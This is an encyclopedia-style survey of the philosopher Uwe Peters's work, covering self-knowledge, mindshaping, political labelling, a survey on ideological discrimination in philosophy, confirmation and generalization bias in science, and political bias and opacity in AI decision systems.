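# Uwe Peters: from the philosophy of mind to the ethics of AI

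## Career, and early work on self-knowledge and mindshaping

Uwe Peters is a philosopher at Utrecht University in the Netherlands who works on bias, the social effects of artificial intelligence and how scientists reason. He began in the philosophy of mind. His early papers are about mindreading, which is working out what mental states someone already has in order to explain or predict what they do. They also cover mindshaping, which is changing people's minds and behaviour to fit shared expectations, for example by telling a child that she is tidy. He began working on AI in about 2021. His subjects there include algorithmic bias, which is an AI system's tendency to treat some people unfairly because of their social identity, and opacity, which means that a decision-maker's decisions rest on internal factors that people do not fully know. Another is explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods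 meant to give people understandable explanations of an AI system's outputs. He also writes often about generics, which are general statements without a quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

According to Utrecht University's page *Dr. Uwe Peters*, Peters finished a three-year carpentry apprenticeship in 2000, then studied philosophy and German at Greifswald (BA 2007). He took an honours degree in 2009 and a master's in 2010 at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. He then completed a second master's, in the philosophy of psychology, at King's College London in 2011, and a PhD there in 2016 under Nick Shea and David Papineau.

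Peters then held several short postdoctoral posts: at KU Leuven in Belgium from 2016 to 2018, at Ruhr University Bochum until January 2019, in the social science department of the University of Applied Sciences Potsdam from February to August 2019, and at the University of Southern Denmark from September 2019 to October 2020. From November 2020 to October 2023 he held a joint post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Bonn's Center for Science and Thought. Between 2020 and 2022 he also took an MSc in the psychology and neuroscience of mental health at King's. He became an assistant professor at Utrecht University in October 2023, and the university still listed him in that post, in theoretical philosophy, in March 2026. In Utrecht's selection of his papers, he is the sole author of everything up to 2019, and the co-authored studies are later.

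### How people know what they believe

Philosophers call belief "transparent" because people can usually settle whether they believe that p just by settling whether p. In an example from Gareth Evans, quoted by Gertler (2011) in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world rather than examining herself. What is true and what people believe often differ, so it isn't obvious why a fact about the world should tell anyone a fact about her own mind.

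*Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief* (Peters 2018) examines the view, then held by several philosophers, that people know their own beliefs by a special route, which develops before the ability to work out anyone else's. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich posit a mechanism that copies a representation from the "belief box" (shorthand for whatever makes a representation function as a belief), puts "I believe that" in front of it, and puts the result back. Peters objects that the mechanism must detect which box it copied from. People also suppose and doubt things, and Nichols and Stich do not explain how the mechanism distinguishes a supposition from a belief. Alvin Goldman's answer is that each type of mental state has its own pattern of neural activity, which introspection recognises. But this does not explain how a child learns that a particular pattern goes with "I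 believe", because while she is reasoning about whether the dog is in the garden, she is aware only of the dog and the garden.

Both theories also predict that children can report their own beliefs before they can report other people's. But Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies in 2001 and found that children get better at attributing false beliefs to themselves and to others at the same ages.

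Peter Carruthers denies that people have any special route to knowing their own beliefs about the world. He thinks they interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, but with more evidence, such as inner speech and feelings. He cites experiments in which people misreport why they chose or did something without realizing they are making it up. He argues that if people feel they have direct access even then, the feeling is poor evidence that they do, and that a theory with one faculty is simpler than a theory with two. Peters accepts a fair amount of this but rejects the claim that people always lack direct access to their propositional attitudes (mental states with a content that fits in a that-clause, such as beliefs, desires and intentions). The experiments show that people often lack it, and Carruthers needs the appeal to simplicity to get from "often" to "always".

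Peters's own account starts with how we find out what other people believe. A child learns that she can find out whether Sally believes it is raining by asking Sally whether it is raining. If the child uses the same method on herself, she finds out whether she believes it is raining by asking herself whether it is raining, as Evans observed.

That explains the question she asks, but not yet the step from "it is raining" to "I believe it is raining". To explain that step, Peters uses a standard test of children's grasp of belief. Sally puts a marble in one box and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a second box. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Three-year-olds say the second box, where the marble is, but from about age four, children say the first. Peters takes the older children to have understood that people act on what they believe, which may differ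 from what is true.

If someone asks such a child to fetch the marble herself, then stops her on the way to ask why she is heading for the second box, she will say, "Because the marble is in it." She doesn't mention her beliefs, because she was working out how to get the marble and needed only the fact for that. So she thinks that people act on their beliefs, but also that she is acting on a fact, and these two thoughts don't fit together. She could decide that she is the exception, but that will be hard to keep up, because sooner or later she will look in the wrong box herself and others will tell her that she only thought the marble was there. Peters argues that it is easier for her to reclassify what she had treated as simply the case as what is the case *for her*, that is, as what she believes. From then on she can use the rule "if p is the case, then I believe that p".

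Taken flatly, the rule would make her omniscient. Peters avoids this by having the child distinguish between how things are from her perspective and how they are regardless of anyone's perspective; the rule applies only to how things are from hers. The reasoning has to happen just once, and it may be unconscious. Afterwards the mind, which saves effort where it can, goes straight from p to "I believe that p". That is why Peters calls the resulting knowledge non-inferential even though inferences set it up. And he thinks it is knowledge: whoever applies the rule has judged that p, judgments mostly go with matching beliefs, and so a self-ascription reached in this way could not easily have been false. ("Mostly", because a bias can keep a judgment from settling into a belief. Alex Byrne had treated the rule as guaranteeing its own truth, and Peters does not.)

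Goldman and Carruthers both argue that such theories are circular. They say that to apply the rule, a person must first know that she is judging, not just supposing, that whales are mammals, which is already self-knowledge. Peters has a good reply. Someone who infers from "whales are mammals" that whales produce milk must judge the premise, but she need not notice that she is judging it. Otherwise infants, who cannot yet represent judgments, could not make simple inferences.

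Gertler's 2011 objection is harder to answer. Asking whether p, she argued, may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Peters can answer this when a person recalls something she already believed, since the judgment then brings the old belief to mind. But when the question makes her think the matter through for the first time, she learns what she believes now, and perhaps nothing about what she believed a minute ago.

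The evidence for the developmental story is also indirect. Peters cites no study testing for the conflict in children, and the matching ages in Wellman's data fit Carruthers's account as well as his own. The case against Carruthers therefore depends on which theory requires less of the mind. Peters counts the effort of each self-ascription, and a direct step takes less effort than an interpretation, while Carruthers counts faculties. Since Peters grants that people come to know many of their other attitudes by interpreting themselves, he needs the direct route in addition to the interpretive one. It therefore matters a lot to his case that the direct route is built from parts the child already has.

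### Does mindshaping come first?

A view that Peters criticised in the same year explains transparency differently. Tanesini, in *Mindshaping and intellectual virtues*, credits this explanation to the philosopher Victoria McGeer. A person who hears "Do you believe that p?" takes it as a request to make up her mind in line with the evidence, so she looks at the evidence. On this view, talk about beliefs serves to regulate minds more than to describe them.

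According to Huebner's review of Tadeusz Zawidzki's 2013 book *Mindshaping*, Matteo Mameli coined the word "mindshaping" in 2001 for cases in which ascribing a mental state to someone sets up expectations that bring the state about. McGeer and Zawidzki built a much bigger claim on this idea. They argue that ascribing beliefs and desires serves primarily to mould people, rather than to find out what they have in mind, as is usually assumed. On their view, mindreading works as well as it does only because this moulding has made people alike and predictable. Everyone in the debate accepts that people do both, but they disagree about which depends on the other.

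Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, discusses the three reasons that advocates usually give for the view. One is that behaviour fits too many interpretations. A man who raises his hand may want to greet a friend, hail a taxi or call a waiter, and the list is in principle endless. His beliefs and desires, whatever they are, also don't fix what he will do next. Yet people interpret one another quickly and fairly well, and McGeer and Zawidzki say they can because shared norms have already narrowed down what anyone is likely to think and do.

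Another consideration is how people respond when an ascription fails. If Jane asserts something and soon after asserts the opposite, a pure mindreader should just update his view of what she believes. People tend to criticise her instead. Zawidzki thinks this makes most sense if the ascription was meant to hold Jane to something.

Some ascriptions come true because someone made them. Peters's example is Will, a passionate cabinetmaker who wishfully believes that his sixteen-year-old son Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker too. Will gives Ron a hand plane and a chisel for his birthdays, shows him how to use them and praises his efforts. Ron enjoys the attention and practises to keep it, and he gradually comes to want to be a cabinetmaker.

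Peters disputes little of this, but he denies that it shows mindshaping comes first. He points out that stereotypes also reduce the number of interpretations, and that they can do so without reshaping anyone's mind if they track how things already are. He draws on the psychologist Lee Jussim (later a co-author of his), who holds that many stereotypes are accurate because people are sensitive to real base rates, and that self-fulfilling prophecies play a small part. This reading of the evidence is contested, but Peters needs only the possibility that stereotypes work this way, because Zawidzki had called the coordination problem "otherwise intractable".

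The criticism of Jane makes just as much sense if ascriptions serve both mindreading and mindshaping. Such criticism might even help mindreading, by keeping people acting as others have predicted. Ron's story shows that ascriptions can change people, but ascriptions could still always involve an attempt to find out the person's mental states.

He also argues against the thesis directly. To ascribe a belief to Jane, in the sense at issue, is to judge that she has it, not merely to say so. People can't judge at will. They need something that looks like evidence, so whoever ascribes a belief to Jane must be tracking signs of what is already in her mind. McGeer and Zawidzki could answer that the ascriber tracks only public conduct, and that Jane is answerable for the claim that it is raining once she has said it. Peters replies that people hold back if she looks unsure when she says it, which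 means that they were watching for conviction or doubt. Wishful thinking could perhaps drive the ascription, as it does with Will, but according to psychological research on motivated reasoning, wishful thinkers still have to muster enough evidence to feel objective. Finally, McGeer and Zawidzki could say that the ascriber is confident of *making* the ascription true. This is plausible when people ascribe attitudes to themselves, since they can then act accordingly, but much less so when they ascribe them to others, whose conduct they don't control. McGeer had written as much in 1996.

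This shows only that ascriptions involve mindreading. Peters's further claim, that mindshaping *depends* on it, rests on what he calls "epistemic oomph", the force an ascription has when the person making it is convinced it is already true. Suppose a mother tells her son that he is a gifted pianist. If he can tell that she only wishes it were true, he will expect her to be less disappointed when he fails, and her words will influence him less. In one line of research, teachers' expectations were self-fulfilling mainly for pupils whose ability they were certain about. William Swann and Robin Ely found in 1984 that when an observer's expectation clashed with a person's view of herself, the expectation tended to come true only if the observer was certain of it and the person was unsure of her own view. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller and colleagues, some schoolchildren were repeatedly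 told that they ought to be tidy and others that they *were* tidy. Those told they were tidy littered much less, and the effect lasted. Those told they ought to be tidy improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as the control group.

An ascription has force only if the speaker believes it and the listener can tell that she does, and mindreading makes both possible. Peters therefore concludes that neither capacity is primary, and that effective mindshaping depends on mindreading as much as effective mindreading depends on mindshaping.

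The littering study supports about half of this. The adults were following an experimenter's plan and didn't need to believe the children were tidy, as long as the children thought they meant it. Peters accepts that mindshaping can happen without sincerity, but adds that keeping up the pretence takes effort people often can't spare. The two capacities also help each other in different ways. Mindshaping makes mindreading more accurate, while mindreading gives people conviction in their views of others, even when those views are wrong. Will is wrong about Ron, for example, and his mistake turns Ron into a cabinetmaker. Finally, all of the evidence concerns people living now, so it doesn't rule out the purely evolutionary claim that ascriptions of belief spread because they shaped minds, whatever else they involve today. Peters recognises this and answers that McGeer and Zawidzki claim more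 than that.

Writing in 2020 about how people ascribe character traits, Westra also argued that mindshaping involves mindreading. To the objection that children in the littering study simply accept what a teacher tells them without considering the teacher's mind, he answered that even three-year-olds trust a speaker less when she seems unsure. He also anticipated that Zawidzki would defend a narrower claim. Zawidzki accepts that mindshaping draws on a simple, implicit kind of mindreading, and denies only that it requires explicit reasoning about full-blown beliefs and desires. Tanesini reads Westra as going further than Peters and holding that mindshaping cannot begin without mindreading. She does not take a side, because her own thesis, that communities produce intellectual virtues in their members by mindshaping, holds either way.

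In the abstract of a June 2026 keynote, *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki still presents mindshaping as an alternative to mindreading accounts of how people coordinate. He says the main challenge is to explain how people can shape one another to meet expectations without prior, reliable mindreading, which is close to Peters's objection. Implicit mindreading might be enough to start the process. Huebner describes the evidence Zawidzki can draw on here, chiefly that infants expect any agent to take an efficient path to its goal and need no concept of belief to do so. That would explain how mindshaping starts, but Peters was asking about people who already ascribe beliefs and desires to each other, and on that question he and Zawidzki still disagree.

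### Political labels

Peters later applied mindshaping to the debate about explanations of AI decisions, and then to politics in *Politicizing Mindshaping*, a chapter for the *Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, edited by Zawidzki and Rémi Tison (2024, according to Utrecht's list). The chapter examines what happens to people when others call them liberal or conservative, and leaves aside the dispute over priority. The term in its title covers any case in which attributing a political orientation to someone gives her political views, or strengthens or changes the ones she has. Teaching someone a political doctrine does not count, because the influence has to come through the attribution.

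Suppose a woman says that abortion is murder. The conservatives around her conclude that she is one of them and shares their whole outlook, although she may have no settled view on immigration or taxes. When she later says something that doesn't fit, they feel betrayed, as they wouldn't if they had guessed wrong about her views on the weather. If she depends on these people, at work or in her family, she has a reason to bring her other opinions into line. Outsiders may also press her to conform. In one experiment with invented groups, participants disapproved more of a member whose belief departed from the group's ideology.

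It is less clear how often this happens. Peters cites studies in which supporters of a right-wing party agreed more with a statement when a label said the party accepted it, and others in which people shifted their opinions towards those of their political group. These people already counted themselves as members, whereas his claim is about labels that come from others. An advertising study is closer to his claim, though the effects it found fall short of a change in political outlook. People who saw an advert for an environmentally friendly product, and knew that an algorithm had picked it for them, afterwards rated themselves as "greener" and were more willing to buy the product and to give to an environmental charity.

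The harm Peters has in mind is polarization. Americans on both sides exaggerate how extreme the other side's moral views are, and their own side's too. By one estimate he cites, only about 20% of Americans actually feel the dislike and distrust of opponents that press reports portray as widespread. If people act on the exaggerated picture, they will be colder towards opponents, who will be colder in return, and the picture will become more accurate. He adds that the same mechanism could do good, for instance by getting people to vote or to take climate change seriously.

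He suspects that people underestimate the harm because so little restrains political labelling. Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood found in 2015 that the implicit bias of American Democrats and Republicans against each other exceeded the bias between white and black participants. Iyengar and colleagues later attributed this to the absence of social norms against disliking political opponents. In a 2019 Pew survey of 10,170 American adults, only 40% of Republicans said it was never acceptable for politicians to ridicule an opponent, and only 26% said the same about calling an opponent's positions evil. Peters does not go as far as asking for the norms that govern talk about race or gender. He thinks that some open aversion between opponents is normal in a democracy, and that calls for civility can silence a marginalized group.

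## Bias in science and philosophy, 2016–2024

While still writing about how individuals know minds, Peters began to ask how researchers' biases affect what their fields come to believe. At first he based his arguments on other people's experiments. From 2018 he also collected data, first by surveying philosophers and later by classifying the claims in published articles.

### A survey of philosophers

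In 2019 Peters used the term "ideological bias" for judging people, or their arguments and theories, by their politics, knowingly or not. This bias is a particular worry for philosophers because they usually can't run an experiment to settle whether, for example, economic equality is just, so they depend on colleagues who disagree with them to find their mistakes. In a 2019 study by Gampa and colleagues, liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's beliefs. If nearly everyone in a department leans the same way politically, some flaws will probably go unnoticed.

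Earlier surveys of philosophers' politics were mostly American and collected little evidence on how philosophers treat political opponents. In *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (2020), Peters, the psychologists Nathan Honeycutt and Lee Jussim, and Andreas De Block, a philosopher at KU Leuven, tried to fill this gap. The four describe themselves as a politically diverse team. In June and July 2018 they recruited people through PHILOS-L, an international mailing list with 11,388 subscribers. After excluding anyone who had not consented or had answered less than half of the questions, they had 794 respondents. Two thirds lived in Europe, and 38% were graduate students. About 75% placed themselves on the left, 11% in the middle and 14% on the right.

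The main questions were about four decisions. Respondents said how often they would view a paper or a grant application negatively because it seemed to take a left- or right-leaning perspective. They also said how often they would be reluctant to invite a left- or right-leaning colleague to a symposium, and how often politics would decide their choice between two equally qualified job candidates. The scale ran from "never" to "all the time", with "occasionally" in the middle. These are the shares who would act against the other side at least occasionally:

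| Decision | Left-leaning respondents, against the right | Right-leaning respondents, against the left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 32% | 20% |
| Assessing a grant application | 42% | 23% |
| Inviting a symposium speaker | 38% | 12% |
| Hiring | 56% | 46% |

The team had predicted that the two sides would be about equally willing to discriminate, but left-leaning respondents were more willing in all four cases. Most of those willing to discriminate said they would do so now and then. Even the highest average, for left-leaning respondents on hiring, was 2.67 on the five-point scale, a little below "occasionally". Only 113 respondents were right-leaning, so the figures for them are less certain. About half of the sample said that discrimination against either side was not at all justified. The further left respondents were, the more justified they found discrimination against the right,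 but there was no matching pattern among right-leaning respondents.

People further to the right also reported more hostility from colleagues (the correlation was 0.47). But eleven comments described pressure on moderates within the left from people further left, including one from a respondent who had not felt comfortable speaking up for Hillary Clinton during the primary.

Some respondents denied that any of this was bias. One compared philosophers' rejection of conservative positions to biologists' rejection of creationism. Peters and colleagues accept that discrimination on political grounds may sometimes be justified, but argue that even people who defend a mistaken view are useful because they force the majority to remember its reasons. This is a good argument for reading such people's papers, but it gives less support for hiring them.

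The survey's biggest problem is that its respondents may not represent the profession. The final sample was about 7% of the mailing list, and people who had met with hostility may have been keener to take part. The team points out that surveys with low response rates are often only slightly less accurate than others, and that its respondents resemble those in other surveys of philosophers in being mostly male, white, left-leaning and analytic. But a sample can match on all of those traits and still contain too many people with a grievance. So the survey shows that a fair number of philosophers are willing to discriminate, but not how common they are in the profession. A smaller problem is that the questions mentioned only "right-leaning" people. Respondents were reminded that this meant the middle of the right, but some may still have had extremists in mind. One refused to invite far-right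 speakers but added that this had no bearing on the centre right.

Peters said in The College Fix's *In papers, grants and hiring, conservatives face discrimination in philosophy departments* that he hoped the survey's results would get the American Philosophical Association to investigate. He later used the survey as evidence about developers in his work on political bias in AI.

### What confirmation bias is for

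People who want more political diversity in universities often argue that critics from the other side limit confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and to ignore or distort evidence against it. Peters had already defended the bias in part in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science* (2018), which rejected the common view that values are always illegitimate when they drive research towards a predetermined conclusion. If each scientist in a group is attached to a different hypothesis, the group may explore the options more thoroughly than impartial scientists would. The models in *Can confirmation bias improve group learning* support this up to a point. Moderate bias keeps people working on theories they would otherwise have dropped, but stronger bias makes them ignore the alternatives altogether, and the community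 can polarize.

Confirmation bias is sometimes useful in science, but that doesn't explain why people have it. In *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?*, Peters (2020) considers why it evolved. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think the bias helps people win arguments by supplying them with points for their own side. Peters replies, following earlier critics, that a good arguer anticipates objections, and the bias makes that harder. Others think it evolved because it helps groups reason. Peters doubts that early human groups had enough variety of opinion for this, and like-minded people with the bias only push one another to more extreme views.

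Peters's own proposal, the "reality-matching account" of confirmation bias, builds on the self-fulfilling prophecies he had used in the mindshaping debate. Suppose a father wrongly believes that his teenage daughter doesn't regularly drink. She notices his good opinion of her, likes it, and starts to turn drinks down. As with mindshaping, this works best if he is convinced, but the evidence is against him and he can't decide to believe it. Confirmation bias keeps him convinced for long enough that his belief can start to come true. Peters suggests that evolution favoured the bias partly because of effects like this.

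People also hold on to beliefs that they don't care about or even dislike. Wishful thinking would explain the father but not these cases, so Peters needs a further argument. He imagines Jack and Jill, who form the same first impression of a stranger and have no stake in whether it is right. Jack gives up his impression at the first contrary sign and has to start again, while Jill reinterprets the sign and keeps treating the stranger as before. People tend to behave as others expect, so Jill's impression may well come true, and keeping it takes her less thought. Peters accepts that harmful stereotypes can come true in the same way, and suggests that in early groups even these would have made people more predictable.

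One objection is that people also show the bias in their beliefs about physics or the climate, which don't come true just because someone clings to them. Peters answers that a general tendency could still have been worth having if beliefs about other people mattered enough. He compares it to our fondness for babies' faces, which also makes us kinder to adults who look a bit like babies.

If he is right, the bias should be stronger for beliefs about people than for beliefs about things. The evidence for this is thin, and Peters acknowledges that no study has compared the two systematically. He contrasts studies of how people judge themselves and others with one in which behavioural ecologists were led to expect different things before observing salamanders. Their expectations skewed what they recorded "only to a small or moderate degree", and Peters then treats this effect as insignificant.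 He is also inconsistent about polarization, which he treats as a drawback when he criticises rival theories but says can be adaptive in his own, because convinced groups are better at changing society to fit their beliefs. If that is true, his rivals can defend their theories with a similar argument.

### A case against political diversity

Peters (2020) applied the same idea to universities in *An argument for egalitarian confirmation bias and against political diversity in academia*. The title seems to contradict the survey paper from the same year, which treated the shortage of moderates and conservatives as a concern.

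The bias in the title is a tendency, which some psychologists and philosophers attribute to progressives, to underestimate real differences between groups, for instance in school results, and to favour information that fits an egalitarian outlook. Peters is cautious about the evidence for it and asks what would follow if it were real. A lecturer with this bias would overestimate some struggling students from stigmatized groups and expect more of them, and they might do better as a result.

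His main evidence is a 1997 study by Madon and colleagues, who tested 1,539 American pupils in mathematics, asked 98 teachers what they thought of them, and looked at the pupils' results a year later. Low achievers whose teachers had greatly overestimated them made especially large gains, and overestimates helped pupils more than underestimates hurt them. So the lecturer would have a less accurate view of her students, but they would learn more. Peters calls this "Mandevillian", after Bernard Mandeville, who argued that private vices can benefit the public. Since most academics are progressive, hiring more non-progressives would make the bias rarer, and students would lose some of the benefit.

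Peters does endorse this argument, but its conclusion is much weaker than the title. He claims to have found one epistemic reason (one to do with knowledge and true belief) against making academia more politically diverse, and it applies to teaching. He says he stands by his earlier case for diversity, which was mainly about research, and he gives no overall verdict.

Peters considers the objection that lecturers could express high expectations without misjudging anybody. He replies, as he did about mindshaping, that pretending takes effort and that students are less moved by praise the speaker doesn't seem to believe.

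The gap between his evidence and his conclusion is a harder problem. Madon studied pupils moving from sixth to seventh grade, not university students. The study also measured the errors in teachers' estimates without relating them to the teachers' politics. Peters mentions in a footnote that Hinnant and colleagues (2009) found low expectations to be as harmful as high ones were helpful. If that holds at universities, any privileged students whom the lecturer underestimates would lose as much as the others gain. The argument makes it conceivable that diversity has a downside, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate its size.

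### Why scientists generalize too far

In *Generalization Bias in Science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue that scientists have an automatic tendency to extend findings from their samples to broader populations, even when the evidence doesn't warrant it and they could have avoided overgeneralizing. On this account, scientists have to stop themselves from generalizing, whereas textbooks usually treat it as a deliberate step taken after checking whether the data allow it.

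Part of the argument is mathematical. To find out exactly which members of a population a claim is true of, a scientist would have to consider every way of dividing them into those it fits and those it doesn't. For a population of *P* people there are 2<sup>*P*</sup> ways, which for 100 people is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Looking only at a few characteristics that might matter, such as age or sex, can still leave too many possibilities, because *k* yes-or-no characteristics produce 2<sup>*k*</sup> subgroups, and each subgroup may fall inside or outside the claim. Five characteristics produce 32 subgroups and over four billion possibilities. Nobody can check them all, so people have to leave out most qualifications.

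Peters and colleagues conclude that some overgeneralization is inevitable and therefore not a bias. Their argument shows that nobody can work out the exact scope of a claim, but this doesn't quite support their conclusion, because a scientist can still avoid making a claim too broad by writing only about "the participants in our study". Peters and colleagues accept that other overgeneralizations are avoidable. They attribute these to a bias and cite psychological experiments as evidence. In a 2015 experiment by Sutherland and colleagues, people tried to memorize statements about invented animals. They misremembered 63.5% of the statements about "many" animals as generics, and giving them another task at the same time made no significant difference. In another experiment, people who learned that 30% of "lorches" had some feature tended to accept that "lorches have" it, while people who started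 from the generic expected over 90% of lorches to have it.

Scientists might be trained out of this, but the authors give reasons to doubt it. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that many psychologists were about as confident in results from small samples as in results from large ones. DeJesus and colleagues (2019) found at least one generic in 89% of 1,149 psychology articles, and no evidence that the articles with generics had larger samples. To their embarrassment, they also found unintended generics in their own papers.

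Publication pressure could explain much of this without any bias, since bold claims are easier to publish. Peters and colleagues think pressure and bias work together. They argue that scientists know about the problem and most would not knowingly mislead, so the pressure must act through a tendency scientists don't notice. But a scientist could also write in generics because everyone in her field does, which is neither dishonest nor a sign of an automatic bias, so Peters and colleagues may have drawn their conclusion too quickly.

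### Reviews of experimental philosophy and medicine

Experimental philosophers, who run studies of people's intuitions about philosophical cases, seemed likely to resist the bias, since philosophy is supposed to teach critical thinking and earlier research had found their results more replicable than psychologists'. In *Hasty Generalizations Are Pervasive in Experimental Philosophy*, Peters and Lemeire (2023) checked 171 articles published in eight journals between January 2017 and January 2023. Each had at least one philosopher among its authors and reported at least one quantitative study.

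They read the abstract, results, discussion and conclusion of each article. They classed an article as "restricted" if all its claims about the results were narrow, for example because they used the past tense ("laypeople judged"), a limited quantifier ("many laypeople") or a hedge such as "may". A single claim about people in general, most philosophers or the human mind made an article "unrestricted", even if its other claims were narrow. They reasoned that authors revise a paper many times, so they probably stand by any broad claim that remains. Two researchers who did not know the project's purpose classified a quarter of the articles again, and their results agreed well with the original coding (kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.74 and 0.81).

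By this measure, 69.6% of the articles were unrestricted. They contained 646 broad claims, nearly 95% of them generics. Almost a third of all articles did not report where the participants came from. Of those that did, 82.4% had sampled only "WEIRD" populations (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Peters and Lemeire found no evidence that articles with broader conclusions had larger or more diverse samples, but those articles were cited more often.

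They point out that a broad claim isn't necessarily hasty. Some philosophical intuitions do seem to be similar across cultures, so a claim about people in general may be true. The pattern is suspicious because most authors gave no justification for generalizing beyond their samples, and those who made broader claims did not have better samples. The 69.6% figure needs careful reading, though, because one loosely worded sentence is enough to put an article in that group. On the other hand, the coding counted hedged generics as restricted, which lowers the figure.

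The review provides much stronger evidence that philosophers overgeneralize than that an automatic bias makes them do it. If broader papers get more citations, ambitious authors have a reason to write them even without such a bias. Separating the two explanations would require testing the researchers themselves, for instance by checking whether they still overgeneralize when they have nothing to gain.

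Peters then turned to medicine, where a generic can mislead doctors and patients because it leaves out how many people a treatment helps. According to Utrecht University's listing, he, H. R. Sherling and B. Chin-Yee published a systematic review of hasty generalizations and generics in medical research in 2024. By then he was also looking for overgeneralization in AI research, and he and Chin-Yee later looked for it in the output of language models.

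## Political bias and opacity in AI decisions, 2021–2024

While Peters was writing about researchers' biases, he also returned to mindreading, which led him to AI. Websites record what people click, buy and "like", and software uses these digital footprints to infer their interests. Some researchers describe this as machines reading minds. In *Reclaiming Control*, Peters (2022) objects that the software has no mind and cannot grasp the difference between how things are and how someone believes them to be. He argues that people do the mindreading, but that some of it takes place in the software.

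The argument relies on a thesis that Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's, looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while a healthy person would remember it. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the job of a belief. Critics answered that the phone book would then be part of everyone's mind. Peters therefore uses five conditions. Four come from Clark and Chalmers: the process would count as thinking if it happened in someone's head, the device is reliably available and typically used, its user automatically accepts what it delivers, and the user can get at it easily. The fifth, from later work, is that device and user continually affect each other, which doesn't happen with a phone book.

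A bookseller reads minds when she keeps notes on her customers, sorts them into groups and works out what a newcomer might like. Online shops do the same with algorithms that their staff keep checking and retraining, so Peters thinks the shops can meet all five conditions. He says the same of some users. For example, someone opens Netflix without knowing what she wants to watch, and her clicks change the suggestions until she finds out, so the software helps her read her own mind.

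Peters thinks there are ethical reasons to accept his extension of Clark and Chalmers's thesis, though he doesn't defend the thesis itself. If a recommendation system is part of a user's mind, altering it without her consent might count as personal assault. If it is part of a company's mind, the company can't as easily deny responsibility for the harm it causes. These conclusions might be useful, but that doesn't make the thesis true. People also ignore many recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they accept them automatically. And if the same software belongs to both minds, a company that retrains it without the user's consent might be assaulting her while altering its own mind. Peters acknowledges that companies own these systems, and hopes that his view would give users more control over them.

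### How an algorithm could become politically biased

Software can infer people's political attitudes. In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Peters (2022) examines what happens when such inferences affect decisions about people. Algorithmic political bias is algorithmic bias that targets people, groups or content for their political orientation. Peters considers only decisions and predictions that depend on political orientation where it should be irrelevant, as in hiring. He leaves out personalized news feeds and content moderation because it is debatable whether political sorting is unfair there.

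A hiring algorithm learns from old CVs that people have labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable". Few applicants state their politics, but a CV can contain hints, such as campaign work, a degree subject, a postcode or a social media link. If a hint often appears in CVs labelled "unsuitable", the algorithm may learn to count it against new applicants. Deleting the obvious hints may not help, because the algorithm can use others instead.

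Peters describes three ways such a pattern can get into the data. In one, employers may have marked down applicants from the other political side, perhaps without noticing, so the labels are wrong. In another, the labels are right but the sample is unrepresentative. For example, if a company trains its algorithm only on hiring in Silicon Valley, where conservatives and the radical left are both scarce, the algorithm may treat their politics as a sign of unsuitability.

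The third way does not require a mistake. Peters imagines a university that awards scholarships using an algorithm trained on its former students' CVs and later achievements. The data are accurate and representative, but liberal students have done worse, for instance because of structural disadvantages. To use invented numbers, suppose that among students with the same grades, 70% of conservatives and 50% of liberals went on to do well. If 100 conservatives and 100 liberals with identical grades apply for 100 scholarships, the algorithm predicts more success for each conservative than for any liberal, so the conservatives get all 100. At those rates, 50 of the rejected liberals would have done well and 30 of the conservatives will not. The algorithm has widened a gap of 20 percentage points in past success to 100 points in awards, although nobody involved was prejudiced.

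Peters argues that this is biased because everyone would call it biased if "liberal" were replaced with "female". That seems right for scholarships. But the substitution can't settle every case, since Peters himself thinks that aversion to people's politics is sometimes justified and that aversion to their gender never is. The example is convincing because politics shouldn't affect a scholarship decision, but people will disagree about whether it should affect other decisions.

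All of his examples of politically biased algorithms are hypothetical. Besides the scholarship case, they include a conservative who applies to run an AI company and a Marxist whom an algorithm fails to recognise as an academic because its training data contained so few Marxist academics. The documented cases in the paper concern gender and race, such as Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which marked down women's CVs. There is also good evidence that people discriminate politically. The paper therefore shows that algorithmic political bias could easily arise, but it does not show that such bias has occurred.

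### Weaker norms

Peters's most distinctive claim is that political bias is more likely than racial or gender bias to get into algorithms, and harder to find once there. He relies on Iyengar and Westwood's comparison of political and racial bias, and on the explanation that norms against political bias are weaker. He used both again in *Politicizing Mindshaping*. Iyengar and Westwood also had participants award a scholarship to one of two students based on their CVs. Most chose the student from their own party, even when the other had better grades, and party affected the choice more than race did.

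Peters worries that political hostility spreads into areas where nearly everyone thinks it doesn't belong, and cites his own survey of philosophers as a sign that it does. If the people who label training data share this hostility, they will rate political opponents unfairly more readily than they would members of another race. They will also be less likely to check themselves for this bias, and have less legal reason to, since private employers in some American states may reject applicants for their political beliefs. People may also be slow to fix an algorithm that disadvantages their political opponents.

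*When do we care about political neutrality?* reports an experiment that partly supports this last point. Participants considered allegations that Facebook had suppressed conservative content. 92% of conservatives and 65% of liberals said this would be political bias if true. Liberals were therefore less likely to see bias against their opponents, though most still did.

The more obvious objection is that even a strong political bias does little harm if employers seldom know applicants' politics, which are harder to guess from a CV than gender or race. Peters replies that software is making politics hard to hide. In a 2021 study, Michal Kosinski trained a facial recognition algorithm to identify which of two people was liberal and which was conservative. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. An applicant could therefore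 be rejected for her politics even if her CV gave no sign of them.

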